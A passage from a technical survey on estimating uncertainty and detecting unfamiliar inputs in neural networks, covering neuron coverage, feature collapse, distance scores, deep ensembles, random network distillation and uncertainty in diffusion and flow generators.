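Here z is the neuron's output, D is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's predicted probabilities, and α is a constant. The state therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as the neuron's activity. For each neuron, a histogram of its states on the training images gives a density κ. The coverage of a state is min(κ(ẑ), r)/r, so any state with a density of at least r counts as fully covered. The method averages coverage over the neurons in each layer, sums these averages across layers, and treats a low total as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

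The method did better on average than 21 earlier ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it accepted 18.3% of unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold, compared with 24.3% for nearest-neighbor distance. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it accepted 40.1%, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method. The histograms for these networks needed only 1,000 training images.

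However, the average includes a weak result. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of places, the CIFAR-100 network accepted 73.6% of them with neuron coverage and 60.7% with nearest-neighbor distance. Performance also depends heavily on the settings. Raising α from 100 to 1,000 lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.55, close to chance.

Keeping a separate histogram for each neuron also misses unusual combinations. If one neuron responded only to age and another only to dose, a child on a full dose would count as fully covered because the records contain children and full doses, even if no child in them received a full dose.

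Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the method to networks that predict numbers. They shifted test data by about four standard deviations and compared neuron coverage with an ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random neurons switched off. Neuron coverage correlated best with the shift on six of ten datasets, although they had tuned its settings on data shifted in the same way. On unshifted data, however, it had the weakest correlation with the size of the network's errors on seven of the ten.

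### Feature collapse

If two inputs have the same features, every score based on those features is the same for both. A classifier is trained only to distinguish its own classes, so its features may leave out information that doesn't help with this. An unfamiliar object can then have features close to those of familiar objects, a problem known as *feature collapse*.

Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur and legs, for instance, which dogs also have. The lesion classifier might similarly place a condition absent from its training data among the photographs of a known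 one.

Earlier layers may keep some of the information that the last ones discard. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, neuron coverage had an AUROC of 0.58 when it used only the last block of layers, and 0.85 when it also used the block before it.

In *neural collapse*, which is different from feature collapse, the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites experiments by Harun and colleagues in which stronger neural collapse improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs but made the network generalize less well to them. Tighter clusters leave more empty space between classes, which helps detection as long as the unfamiliar inputs land in that space.

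### Networks that preserve distance

One way to prevent feature collapse is to require the network to keep different inputs apart:

$$a\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert\;\le\;b\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad a>0.$$

The lower bound rules out two different inputs having the same features. A residual network, whose blocks each add a correction g(x) to their input x, can be made to enforce this bound. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor of c, and c is below 1, two inputs leave the block at least 1 − c times as far apart as they entered. Spectral normalization keeps c small by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

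The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and 20 blocks, it ensures only that the final distance is at least a millionth of the original. The guarantee also cannot hold for all possible images if the network has fewer features than inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and any continuous function that maps all such images to 1,024 features must give some different images the same features.

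A more basic problem is that the inequality preserves distance between raw inputs, which is a poor guide to similarity. A network that uses it to keep every dog away from every cat in feature space must also keep a bright photograph of a cat away from a dark one. Müller and Hein report that Gaussian mixtures fitted to features have worked on small datasets with changes to training such as spectral normalization, but that attempts to apply them to existing ImageNet classifiers have failed.

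### Missing features and irrelevant features

A distance score can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score gives too much weight to the wrong features. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses features to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. It learns from examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. They attribute the oracle's remaining error (1 minus its AUROC) to *indistinguishable features*.

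They then gave the Mahalanobis score a smaller advantage. They found the main directions in which the features vary across familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. They attribute that part of the error to *irrelevant features*, which explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle for the two vision transformers.

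The helpful directions depended on what the score had to detect, so choosing them required knowing in advance what to expect. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, made the score worse at detecting textures and images from iNaturalist.

The error from indistinguishable features fell only slowly as models got larger. With the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of internet images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. A nonlinear detector might separate images that a linear oracle cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any method that uses these features.

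The oracle may also make features look more useful than they are. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a similar linear detector to features. When the unfamiliar test images came from a collection used in the fitting, the detector's average AUROC was 0.989 for ImageNet classifiers and 0.945 for CIFAR-100 classifiers. When they came from a new collection, it fell to 0.917 and 0.747, because much of the detector's apparent performance came from recognizing particular collections. The CIFAR-100 result was worse than the 0.808 achieved by a score that used no unfamiliar images.

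*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that features can contain information that the usual scores don't use. The researchers collected 655 ImageNet photographs whose official labels were wrong and whose real subjects lay outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They tested vision-language models, which represent images and words in the same feature space. With only the names of the ImageNet classes, the best scores classified an average of 77.8% of these photographs as familiar. Adding the correct names of the unfamiliar subjects lowered this to 13.8%, so the features could distinguish most of the photographs when the right alternatives were available. Names generated by a language model that had not seen the answers lowered the figure only to 58.6%.

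### Comparison with softmax confidence

The simplest alternative to a distance is softmax confidence, the classifier's probability for its top class. The classifier calculates this from the same features, so it cannot distinguish images that have the same features. Softmax confidence also measures uncertainty about the label, which can be high for a familiar image and low for an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. ImageNet photographs that show several objects often produce low confidence, and softmax-based scores could barely distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD photographs, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

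Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-18 | Largest DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 83.2% | 56.2% |
| Textures | 71.0% | 48.0% |
| iNaturalist | 73.9% | 44.8% |

Three related scores, which use the raw class scores or the spread of the probabilities, also averaged more than 60%. For a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, all four scores accepted about 95% of the examples from a different dataset, which is no better than chance. But that dataset is for the same task, so the classifier may have classified many of those examples correctly.

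### The case for feature distances

Recent benchmarks are more favourable, especially for large classifiers with extensive pretraining. The table gives FPR@95 from two of them. Müller and Hein's figures are averages over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar images. The other columns give results on Rozumnyi and colleagues' mislabelled photographs for a strong classifier, EVA02-L, and an older one, ResNet-50.

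| Score | 44 classifiers | Mislabelled photos, EVA02-L | Mislabelled photos, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Nearest neighbor | 48.9% | 75.3% | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 66.7% | 91.0% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled to length 1 | 34.9% | 65.0% | 82.3% |
| Neuron coverage | not tested | 66.9% | 96.6% |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of these scores in every column once the features are scaled. Its advantage over softmax confidence is large on the ordinary benchmarks but only a few points on the mislabelled photographs. Nearest-neighbor distance does worse than softmax confidence on those photographs, and neuron coverage on ResNet-50 is slightly worse than chance.

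Performance depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes. With EVA02-L, the best of 21 detectors for each collection accepted 1.2% of the plant images, 5.8% of a varied collection of outside objects, 16.9% of NINCO and 65.0% of the mislabelled photographs. Choosing the detector after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

Some earlier failures came from faulty tests. Many collections of supposedly unfamiliar images contain objects from the ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts those images is counted as making an error. For one collection of species, EVA02-L accepted 40.2% of the images in the full set but only 15.1% in a hand-cleaned sample.

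Pretraining makes the good results harder to interpret. Before its final training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes. Li and colleagues found that models with this kind of pretraining detected ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet-21k, much more easily. Such a model may separate an "unfamiliar" object from the 1,000 classes because it has already learned to recognize it. This is useful to anyone whose anomalies resemble the pretraining data, but it is weak evidence about objects that appear in none of the model's training data.

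With a well-pretrained model and scaled features, distance scores reliably detect blank or noisy images and objects that look clearly different from every training class. They would probably flag a photograph with no skin in it, but could easily miss a rare condition that resembles a common one. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison of 22 scores, those based on predicted probabilities were best at identifying wrong answers on familiar images. For convolutional networks, feature distances became more competitive as the images became less familiar.

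## Ensemble disagreement and random network distillation

A distance in feature space depends on one trained network, so it misses differences that the network's features don't capture. The deep ensemble method trains several networks for the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. Two networks may classify the training photographs equally well but rely on different details, such as a lesion's color in one and the shape of its border in the other. Their predictions can then differ on a photograph in which those details conflict.

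### Turning several predictions into one number

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The recipe takes one architecture and one training set, and trains M networks that differ only in their random initial weights and, usually, in the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities p₁, …, p_M, and its disagreement is

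$$\hat I(x)=H\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)\Big]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big[p_m(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, computed with M networks instead of all the values of θ that are plausible given the data. The method does not ensure that the M networks are representative of those values.

Suppose the lesion classifier has only two labels, benign and malignant, and the clinic trains four copies of it.

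| Photograph | Members' probabilities of malignancy | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members unsure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Members split | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All members confident | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

As with the coins, the average prediction is the same in the top two rows, but the disagreement differs. In the bottom row, disagreement is zero whether or not the lesion is malignant.

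For networks that predict a number, the disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions. If three members predict 10, 12 and 14, the variance is 8/3, or about 2.7. Each member can also predict the variance of the noise in the outcome, and the average of these predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why members agree near the data

Training penalizes each member for errors on the training examples. If the clinic has 1,000 similar photographs and 90% of the lesions in them are malignant, each member does best by predicting about 0.9 for that kind of photograph, so the members' predictions end up close together. Where there are no training examples, the loss does not depend directly on the output. The prediction there depends on the random initialization, the architecture and what the network learned from examples elsewhere. The members may differ there, but training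 does not reward them for differing.

Ensemble members can agree exactly even where their prediction is uncertain. Suppose each member is a straight line with two weights, fitted to the 100 measurements at x = 0 and the 100 at x = 1. The squared error has a single minimum, so every member converges to the same line whatever its starting weights. Disagreement at x = 10 is therefore zero, although the standard error of the fitted line there is 1.35σ. If the true relationship bends after x = 1, all the members are wrong by the same amount.

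Ensemble members can disagree when the data don't determine all of a model's weights. Suppose each member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has the input (1, 0) and the label 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because the second feature is always zero. After training, all members predict 3 at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) each predicts its own initial value of w₂. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the predictions at (0, 1) is α².

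The disagreement at (0, 1) correctly marks a direction without data, but its size is the square of a number the programmer chose. Disagreement also does not depend on the amount of data at (1, 0), where one example removes it as completely as 1,000 would.

### Randomized priors and the epinet

Randomized priors make the choice of scale explicit. Each ensemble member has its own fixed random network, like the random prior that Lobel and colleagues added to their Coin Flip Network. Away from the training data, these networks can differ, and the scale of their outputs represents how much the outcome might vary before anyone has seen data.

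Cost is another difficulty, since an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much training. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, note that this usually limits ensembles to ten members or fewer. The limit matters more for ensembles of large models, such as value functions, reward models or diffusion models. Their alternative, the *epinet*, is a small network that attaches to an ordinary one, including one that somebody else has already trained:

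$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma_{\text{learned}}(\varphi(x),z)+\sigma_{\text{prior}}(\varphi(x),z).$$

Here μ(x) is the output of the large, ordinary network, φ(x) contains features from inside it, and z is a list of random numbers. The two σ terms make up the epinet, and training changes only the learned one. Each draw of z gives a different prediction, so a hundred draws serve as a hundred ensemble members. The large network needs to run only once per input because z affects only the epinet.

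Osband and colleagues judge such models by their *joint predictions*, which assign probabilities to several outcomes together. For example, the well-studied fair coin and the trick coin described earlier both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. Over two flips, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 1/4 with the fair coin, while two heads and two tails each have a probability of 1/2 with the trick coin. Treating the trick coin's flips as independent gives a logarithmic loss of 2 bits on every pair, compared with 1 bit for the correct joint prediction, but the two predictions score the same on any single flip. Osband and colleagues prove that a model can do well on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

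On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, even though it had fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. The epinet hardly changed the original network's accuracy or its score on single images. However, an epinet that takes its features from the last hidden layer inherits feature collapse.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced as an exploration bonus, needs no labels and only two networks. The *target* network has random weights that never change. The *predictor* has the same architecture and different random weights, and it trains to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The novelty of an input x is the predictor's remaining error, averaged over the networks' K outputs:

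$$e^2(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2,$$

where u is the predictor and g is the target. The target's outputs have no meaning. They are useful because the predictor can match them only where it has had practice.

In the two-weight model, suppose the target's weights are (0.7, −1.2), the predictor's weights start at (0.1, 0.4), and all the training inputs are (1, 0). After training, the predictor's weights are (0.7, 0.4), so its squared error is 0 at (1, 0) and (0.4 + 1.2)² = 2.56 at (0, 1). Over many random choices of both networks, the average squared error at (0, 1) is 2α², the variance of the difference between two independent weights. Half of that, α², is the ensemble's variance at the same point.

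### Why the labels cancel out

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that the same relation holds for infinitely wide neural networks. In that limit, a network trains like a linear model with fixed features. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f₀ for the network's function before training. The *neural tangent kernel* Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. After training to convergence on squared error, the network's output is

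$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big[Y-f_0(X)\big].$$

The kernel is the same for every random start, so the labels add the same amount, Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y, to every member's prediction. This shifts the average and cancels out of the variance. For RND, let e₀ = u₀ − g be the error before training. The predictor follows the same equation with the target's outputs as its labels, which gives

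$$e_\infty(x)=e_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}e_0(X).$$

This has the same form as the random part of f∞, with e₀ in place of f₀. The predictor's start and the target are independent draws from one distribution, so e₀ has twice the variance of f₀. Therefore

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[e_\infty^2(x)\big]=\operatorname{Var}\big[f_\infty(x)\big].$$

RND may give a less variable estimate than an ensemble. Zanger and colleagues show that half the error of an RND network with K outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members. The standard deviation of either estimate is √(2/K) times its mean, which works out to 71% of the mean for a five-member ensemble (K = 4) and 6% for RND with 512 outputs.

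The proof assumes that the ensemble members, the predictor and the target share an architecture and a method of drawing initial weights. It also assumes that training uses the whole of a fixed dataset at every step, takes infinitesimally small steps and runs to convergence. Most importantly, it assumes infinite width, which rules out the feature learning through which ordinary networks come to represent fur or skin texture. Zanger and colleagues checked the result with two-layer networks, ten training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between RND and an ensemble shrank as the networks became wider, including at widths used in practice. They leave open how far the result applies to networks that learn features, or to a reinforcement learning agent whose data keep changing.

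Under these assumptions, disagreement and RND error measure coverage. They depend on the data only through where the training inputs lie, relative to the kernel and the distribution of initial functions. If a clinic replaced its dermatologists' diagnoses with random ones, the predictions would change but the uncertainty estimates would stay the same. For RND this holds at any width, because its training never uses the labels. Disagreement in ordinary ensembles can depend on the labels, because the labels affect which features the members learn.

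Both measures also fall to zero at every training input, so in this limit they are the same after one visit as after a thousand. RND bonuses did fall with repeated visits in Lobel and colleagues' tests, probably because training had not converged. If so, how closely the bonuses resemble a count depends on how long the predictor trains, which the theory does not model.

### One hidden bit, and the dispute over "reducible"

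Young's two-region problem shows what a measure of coverage can get right. All the training data lie in the region X = 0, where the labels are independent coin flips. In the region X = 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which was set by one fair coin flip.

The training data are equally probable under either value of J, so by Bayes' rule the two values remain equally likely after any number of these examples. Total uncertainty at X = 1 is 1 bit. Knowing J would remove all of it, so the epistemic part is 1 bit and the aleatoric part is 0. A single example at X = 1 would reveal J.

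A local count correctly flags X = 1 as unknown, because the count there stays at zero however large the dataset grows. RND should flag it too, since its predictor was not trained on any data at X = 1. The size of the whole training set would be a misleading measure of uncertainty at that point.

In a noisy version, the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. One label from X = 1 lowers it to 0.146 nats, and a second lowers it to 0.083 nats on average. If one training example in a million came from X = 1, the uncertainty would eventually disappear, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty would remain after 780,000 examples.

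Young uses the construction to challenge a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. The whole bit is epistemic under the usual measure, mutual information, but not under this definition if "more training data" means more draws from the same source. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would remove.

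Defenders can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some possible evidence. That reading removes the contradiction, as Young accepts, and the definition then covers the hidden bit. But many systems are built on the narrower reading. A program that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source would take all its new samples at X = 0. Researchers also validate estimators by checking that epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows, a test that a correct estimator would fail on this problem.

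New data can even raise epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and the outcome are independent fair coin flips, so knowing J doesn't help predict the outcome. A sensor then reveals whether the two match. The outcome is still 50/50, but learning J would now reveal it, so epistemic uncertainty has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Young also found a small increase of this kind in a regression problem, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points rose from 2 to 32. An estimate of the form 1/√n can never show such an increase, because counts only go up as data arrive.

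### When disagreement measures the training procedure

In a faithful ensemble for the noisy problem, half the members would predict 0.1 at X = 1 and half would predict 0.9, like the split members in the lesion table. Their disagreement would be 0.53 bits, the correct value. Young tested whether training produces such a split.

Each ensemble had eight small networks trained on a stream of new versions of the problem. In every version, the networks received 12 random bits, which represented the data at X = 0, and had to predict the label at X = 1. The hidden bit was different each time. The disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout.

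All eight networks learned to predict 50%, which is the best prediction with no information about J. Better training eliminated their disagreement by removing the differences between them, so the formula classified all the uncertainty as aleatoric. The test represents models that train across many tasks and receive each new dataset as an input. A lesion ensemble that trains once on one dataset differs because its training does not determine a single best answer far from the data.

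Young analyses that case with linear models that have more weights than training examples. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at x is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. In the two-weight model, this gives α² at (0, 1), as before. If the true weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖P_N x‖², so the ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Experiments with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Changing α from about 0.03 to 10 multiplied the variance by 100,000 without any change to the data.

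Changing α multiplies the variance by the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. It does change an exploration bonus or a pessimistic penalty, because these depend on the size of the estimate. Setting α equal to τ would correct the scale, but τ describes functions nobody has observed.

### Graph networks that agree without data

The architecture can also make ensemble members agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that process graphs, such as road maps or molecules, by repeatedly combining information from neighboring nodes. On one road network, the task was to predict traffic speeds at places without measurements. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is high when a prediction gives the true speed a low probability density, so confident errors raise it sharply.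 The last column shows the typical error in the predicted speed, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | NLL | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline but had a much worse NLL, because it was overconfident. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose where there were measurements, whereas an uncertainty estimate based on coverage should fall there.

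On the other datasets, the ensembles helped only slightly. For classification, an ensemble raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known results on images. For regression, the usual gain was about 5%, and most of it came from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. A network with the members' average weights generally performed worse than a single member, so the members had different weights even though they had learned nearly the same function.

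Vieira and colleagues trace this to smoothness. At nodes with training labels, each member's deviation from the ensemble average is close to zero because all the members fit the labels. Combining information from neighbors keeps predictions similar between adjacent nodes, so the deviation can grow only slowly with distance from the labels. If the deviation is d at a node k steps from the nearest label, the squared changes in deviation along the path must add up to at least d²/k. If the network's smoothness limits that total to 0.01, the deviation four steps away is at most 0.2. Their theorem extends this reasoning to the whole graph.

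The small disagreement would be justified if traffic speeds were as smooth as the networks assume. The Gaussian process also assumes smoothness, but it was more uncertain away from the measurements and had a far better NLL, so the ensemble was overconfident on this road network. Smoothness doesn't fully explain the failure, because the Bayesian network has a similar architecture and avoided it.

### More training data and weaker detection

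Even a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty can become less useful for detecting OOD inputs as the dataset grows. Li and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier that sorted airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a network trained on ImageNet. They approximated the range of plausible weights with a Gaussian and averaged the predictions over it. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection performance fell toward that of a single classifier with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

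In the straight-line example, taking 20,000 measurements at x = 0 and x = 1 instead of 200 reduces the standard error at x = 10 from 1.35σ to 0.135σ. If the relationship really is linear, this lower uncertainty is correct. But x = 10 is as far from the data as before, and a detector with a fixed threshold may now accept it.

Li and colleagues conclude that measuring epistemic uncertainty is a different task from OOD detection. They are right, but performance need not decline in every case. The standard error in the line example falls by the same factor everywhere, so it still ranks x = 10 far above x = 0. Total uncertainty is more vulnerable because its epistemic part shrinks until it is small relative to the noise. Their experiment also covers only the last layer of one network.

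### The case for ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles by comparing them with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. The bootstrap gives the training examples random weights, retrains the model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting predictions indicates how much the model would have changed with a different sample of data. For a two-class problem with a large number n of examples, they show that mutual information is approximately

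$$I\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)},$$

where p is the true probability and p̂ is the model's estimate of it. For a coin, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, so the mutual information is 1/(2n) nats. That is 0.0007 bits for coin B's 1,000 flips, which agrees with the exact value, and 0.07 bits for coin A's ten flips, where the exact value is 0.06. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimates this quantity correctly as n grows.

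They then split the bootstrap estimate into two components, one from reweighting the data and the other from random starts and the order of training examples. A deep ensemble leaves the data unchanged, so it can measure only the second component. The table gives average sizes relative to that component, from four classification tasks. Its last column is a rough ratio calculated from the other two columns.

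| Training data | Component from reweighting | Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement as a share of the full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |

Randomness in training accounted for most of the bootstrap estimate in every task, though its share was lowest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. Ensembles captured most of this component and ranked inputs in nearly the same order as the bootstrap estimate, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.

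This supports using ensembles to approximate the bootstrap with less compute, but it doesn't establish that either is correct for neural networks. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth, that the data determine its parameters, and that training finds the best fit. Under those assumptions, random starts make no difference, as with the straight line, and a deep ensemble would show no disagreement. In the experiments, random starts accounted for most of the difference, so the networks did not meet the proof's conditions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Young's problem also violates them, because the training data do not determine J.

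Ensembles also have a good practical record on images. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement among 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.948. The AUROC was 0.906 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data.

They argue that disagreement caused by random starts mainly reflects how sensitive the optimizer is to chance, so they also vary how much of each batch the members train on. One member trains on the half that is currently hardest for it, another on the whole batch, and the rest on shares in between. This trains each member for a different degree of change between training and use. The researchers also replace the usual disagreement formula with one based on the highest and lowest probability that any member gives each class.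 On CIFAR-100, either change alone raised the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.916, and both together raised it to 0.925. Ordinary ensembles therefore lack some useful disagreement because their members train alike, and the usual formula fails to measure some of the disagreement that is there.

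## Image, video and robot-action generators

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a few sums are enough to calculate an ensemble's disagreement. An image, video or robot-action generator has too many possible outputs to list, and most requests have many correct ones.

Suppose two copies of an image generator learn to produce photographs of a coin after a toss, and only the side facing up matters.

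| What the copies learned | First copy | Second copy | Variety within each copy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | Half heads | Half heads | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two different trick coins | Always heads | Always tails | 0 | 1 bit |

The outputs in the first row should vary, because tosses vary. In the second row, each copy gives the same output every time, so the uncertainty is visible only when someone compares the two copies. Variety among a generator's outputs is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because that uncertainty is about the whole distribution of outputs the generator has learned for a request.

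### Uncertainty about a whole distribution

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes physicists who use generators in place of slow simulations of particle detectors. They need to know how wrong a histogram of many samples might be, and have little use for the uncertainty of a single simulated particle shower. They can estimate the histogram's uncertainty by comparing histograms from the members of an ensemble. As with classifiers, however, if all the members train on the same data, this comparison misses the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data.

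In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) trained 30 small generators that differed only in their random starts, using points in a plane arranged in a ring of eight clusters. They measured how much the generators varied in precision, roughly the share of a generator's output that belongs to the real distribution, and recall, the share of the real distribution that its output covers. This spread grew as they cut the training set from 10,000 points to 2,500, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. But it also changed with network size when the data stayed the same, and was smallest for the two middle sizes. They varied only the total amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the spread would reveal a gap in one part of the ring.

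A generator used in a robot or a clinic needs an uncertainty score for each request. To compute that score, a method has to separate the randomness in the generator's outputs from its epistemic uncertainty.

### Where the randomness enters

A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps. At step t, the network predicts the noise ε in the partly cleaned image x_t, and the next image is

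$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t-b_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\eta_t,$$

where a_t and b_t are fixed numbers and η_t is a little fresh noise. A flow-matching model also starts with noise, but its network predicts a velocity v(x, s), the direction and speed in which the output should move at time s. Following the velocities from s = 0 to s = 1 turns the noise into an image or a movement, with no fresh noise on the way.

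In both kinds of model, the variety of outputs comes from random noise, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the weights θ. Most of the methods below therefore hold the noise or the partly finished output fixed and vary the weights. They assess an output the model is about to generate, a different task from judging an existing photograph by the model's denoising error.

DECU compares the members of an ensemble of diffusion models. Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, use the members' denoising means, which are the next images they would produce on average from the same partly cleaned image. The score combines the squared distances D_ij between each pair of M members. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, adapt it to flows with the formula

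$$-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-D_{ij}}\Big).$$

The score is 0 when two ensemble members agree exactly and approaches a maximum of ln 2 as they move further apart. Berry, Brando and Meger tested DECU on ImageNet with an ensemble designed to need less computation than separately trained models, and report that it estimated epistemic uncertainty effectively. DECU can also map the uncertainty at each pixel.

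### Laplace approximations: BayesDiff and FLARE

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It treats weights near the trained ones as plausible too, using a Gaussian that is narrow in directions where a change would quickly raise the training loss. BayesDiff applies this to the network's last layer and tracks the image's variance through the denoising steps.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, object that BayesDiff adds the fresh noise to the uncertainty from the weights, and that the last layer alone leaves out much of what the network might have learned differently. Their method, FLARE, fixes all the noise and tracks only the covariance Σ that comes from the weights:

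$$\Sigma_{t-1}=a_t^2\,\Sigma_t+b_t^2\,J_t\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}J_t^\top.$$

J_t contains the gradients of the noise prediction with respect to the weights, and H collects the same gradients over the training data. The new term at each step has the form of the elliptical score, with gradients in place of features. It is small if the training examples have already determined the weights that matter for this step. The output is a variance for every number in the generated sample, and the score is their sum. The formula carries earlier uncertainty forward by a fixed factor, which is a simplification because a change in x_t would also change the network's next prediction.

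For a large network, H would be too big to invert. FLARE keeps a random subset of the weights from all layers (4,412 out of 72,496 in one experiment), but it still has to calculate gradients at every denoising step.

In one test, the training points formed nine clusters on a grid, so the regions without data were known. The generator sometimes placed points in the empty space between clusters. BayesDiff gave many of these points low uncertainty, while FLARE gave them high uncertainty. The other tests measured sample quality. Gupta and colleagues generated three kinds of wavy time series, discarded the most uncertain samples, and trained a classifier to tell the rest from real data. Chance accuracy is 50%, so if discarding samples lowers the classifier's accuracy from 70% to 55%, it closes 75% of the gap to chance. FLARE closed 74% to 93% of this gap, BayesDiff closed 10% to 42%, and a version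 of FLARE limited to the last layer closed between −19% and 59%.

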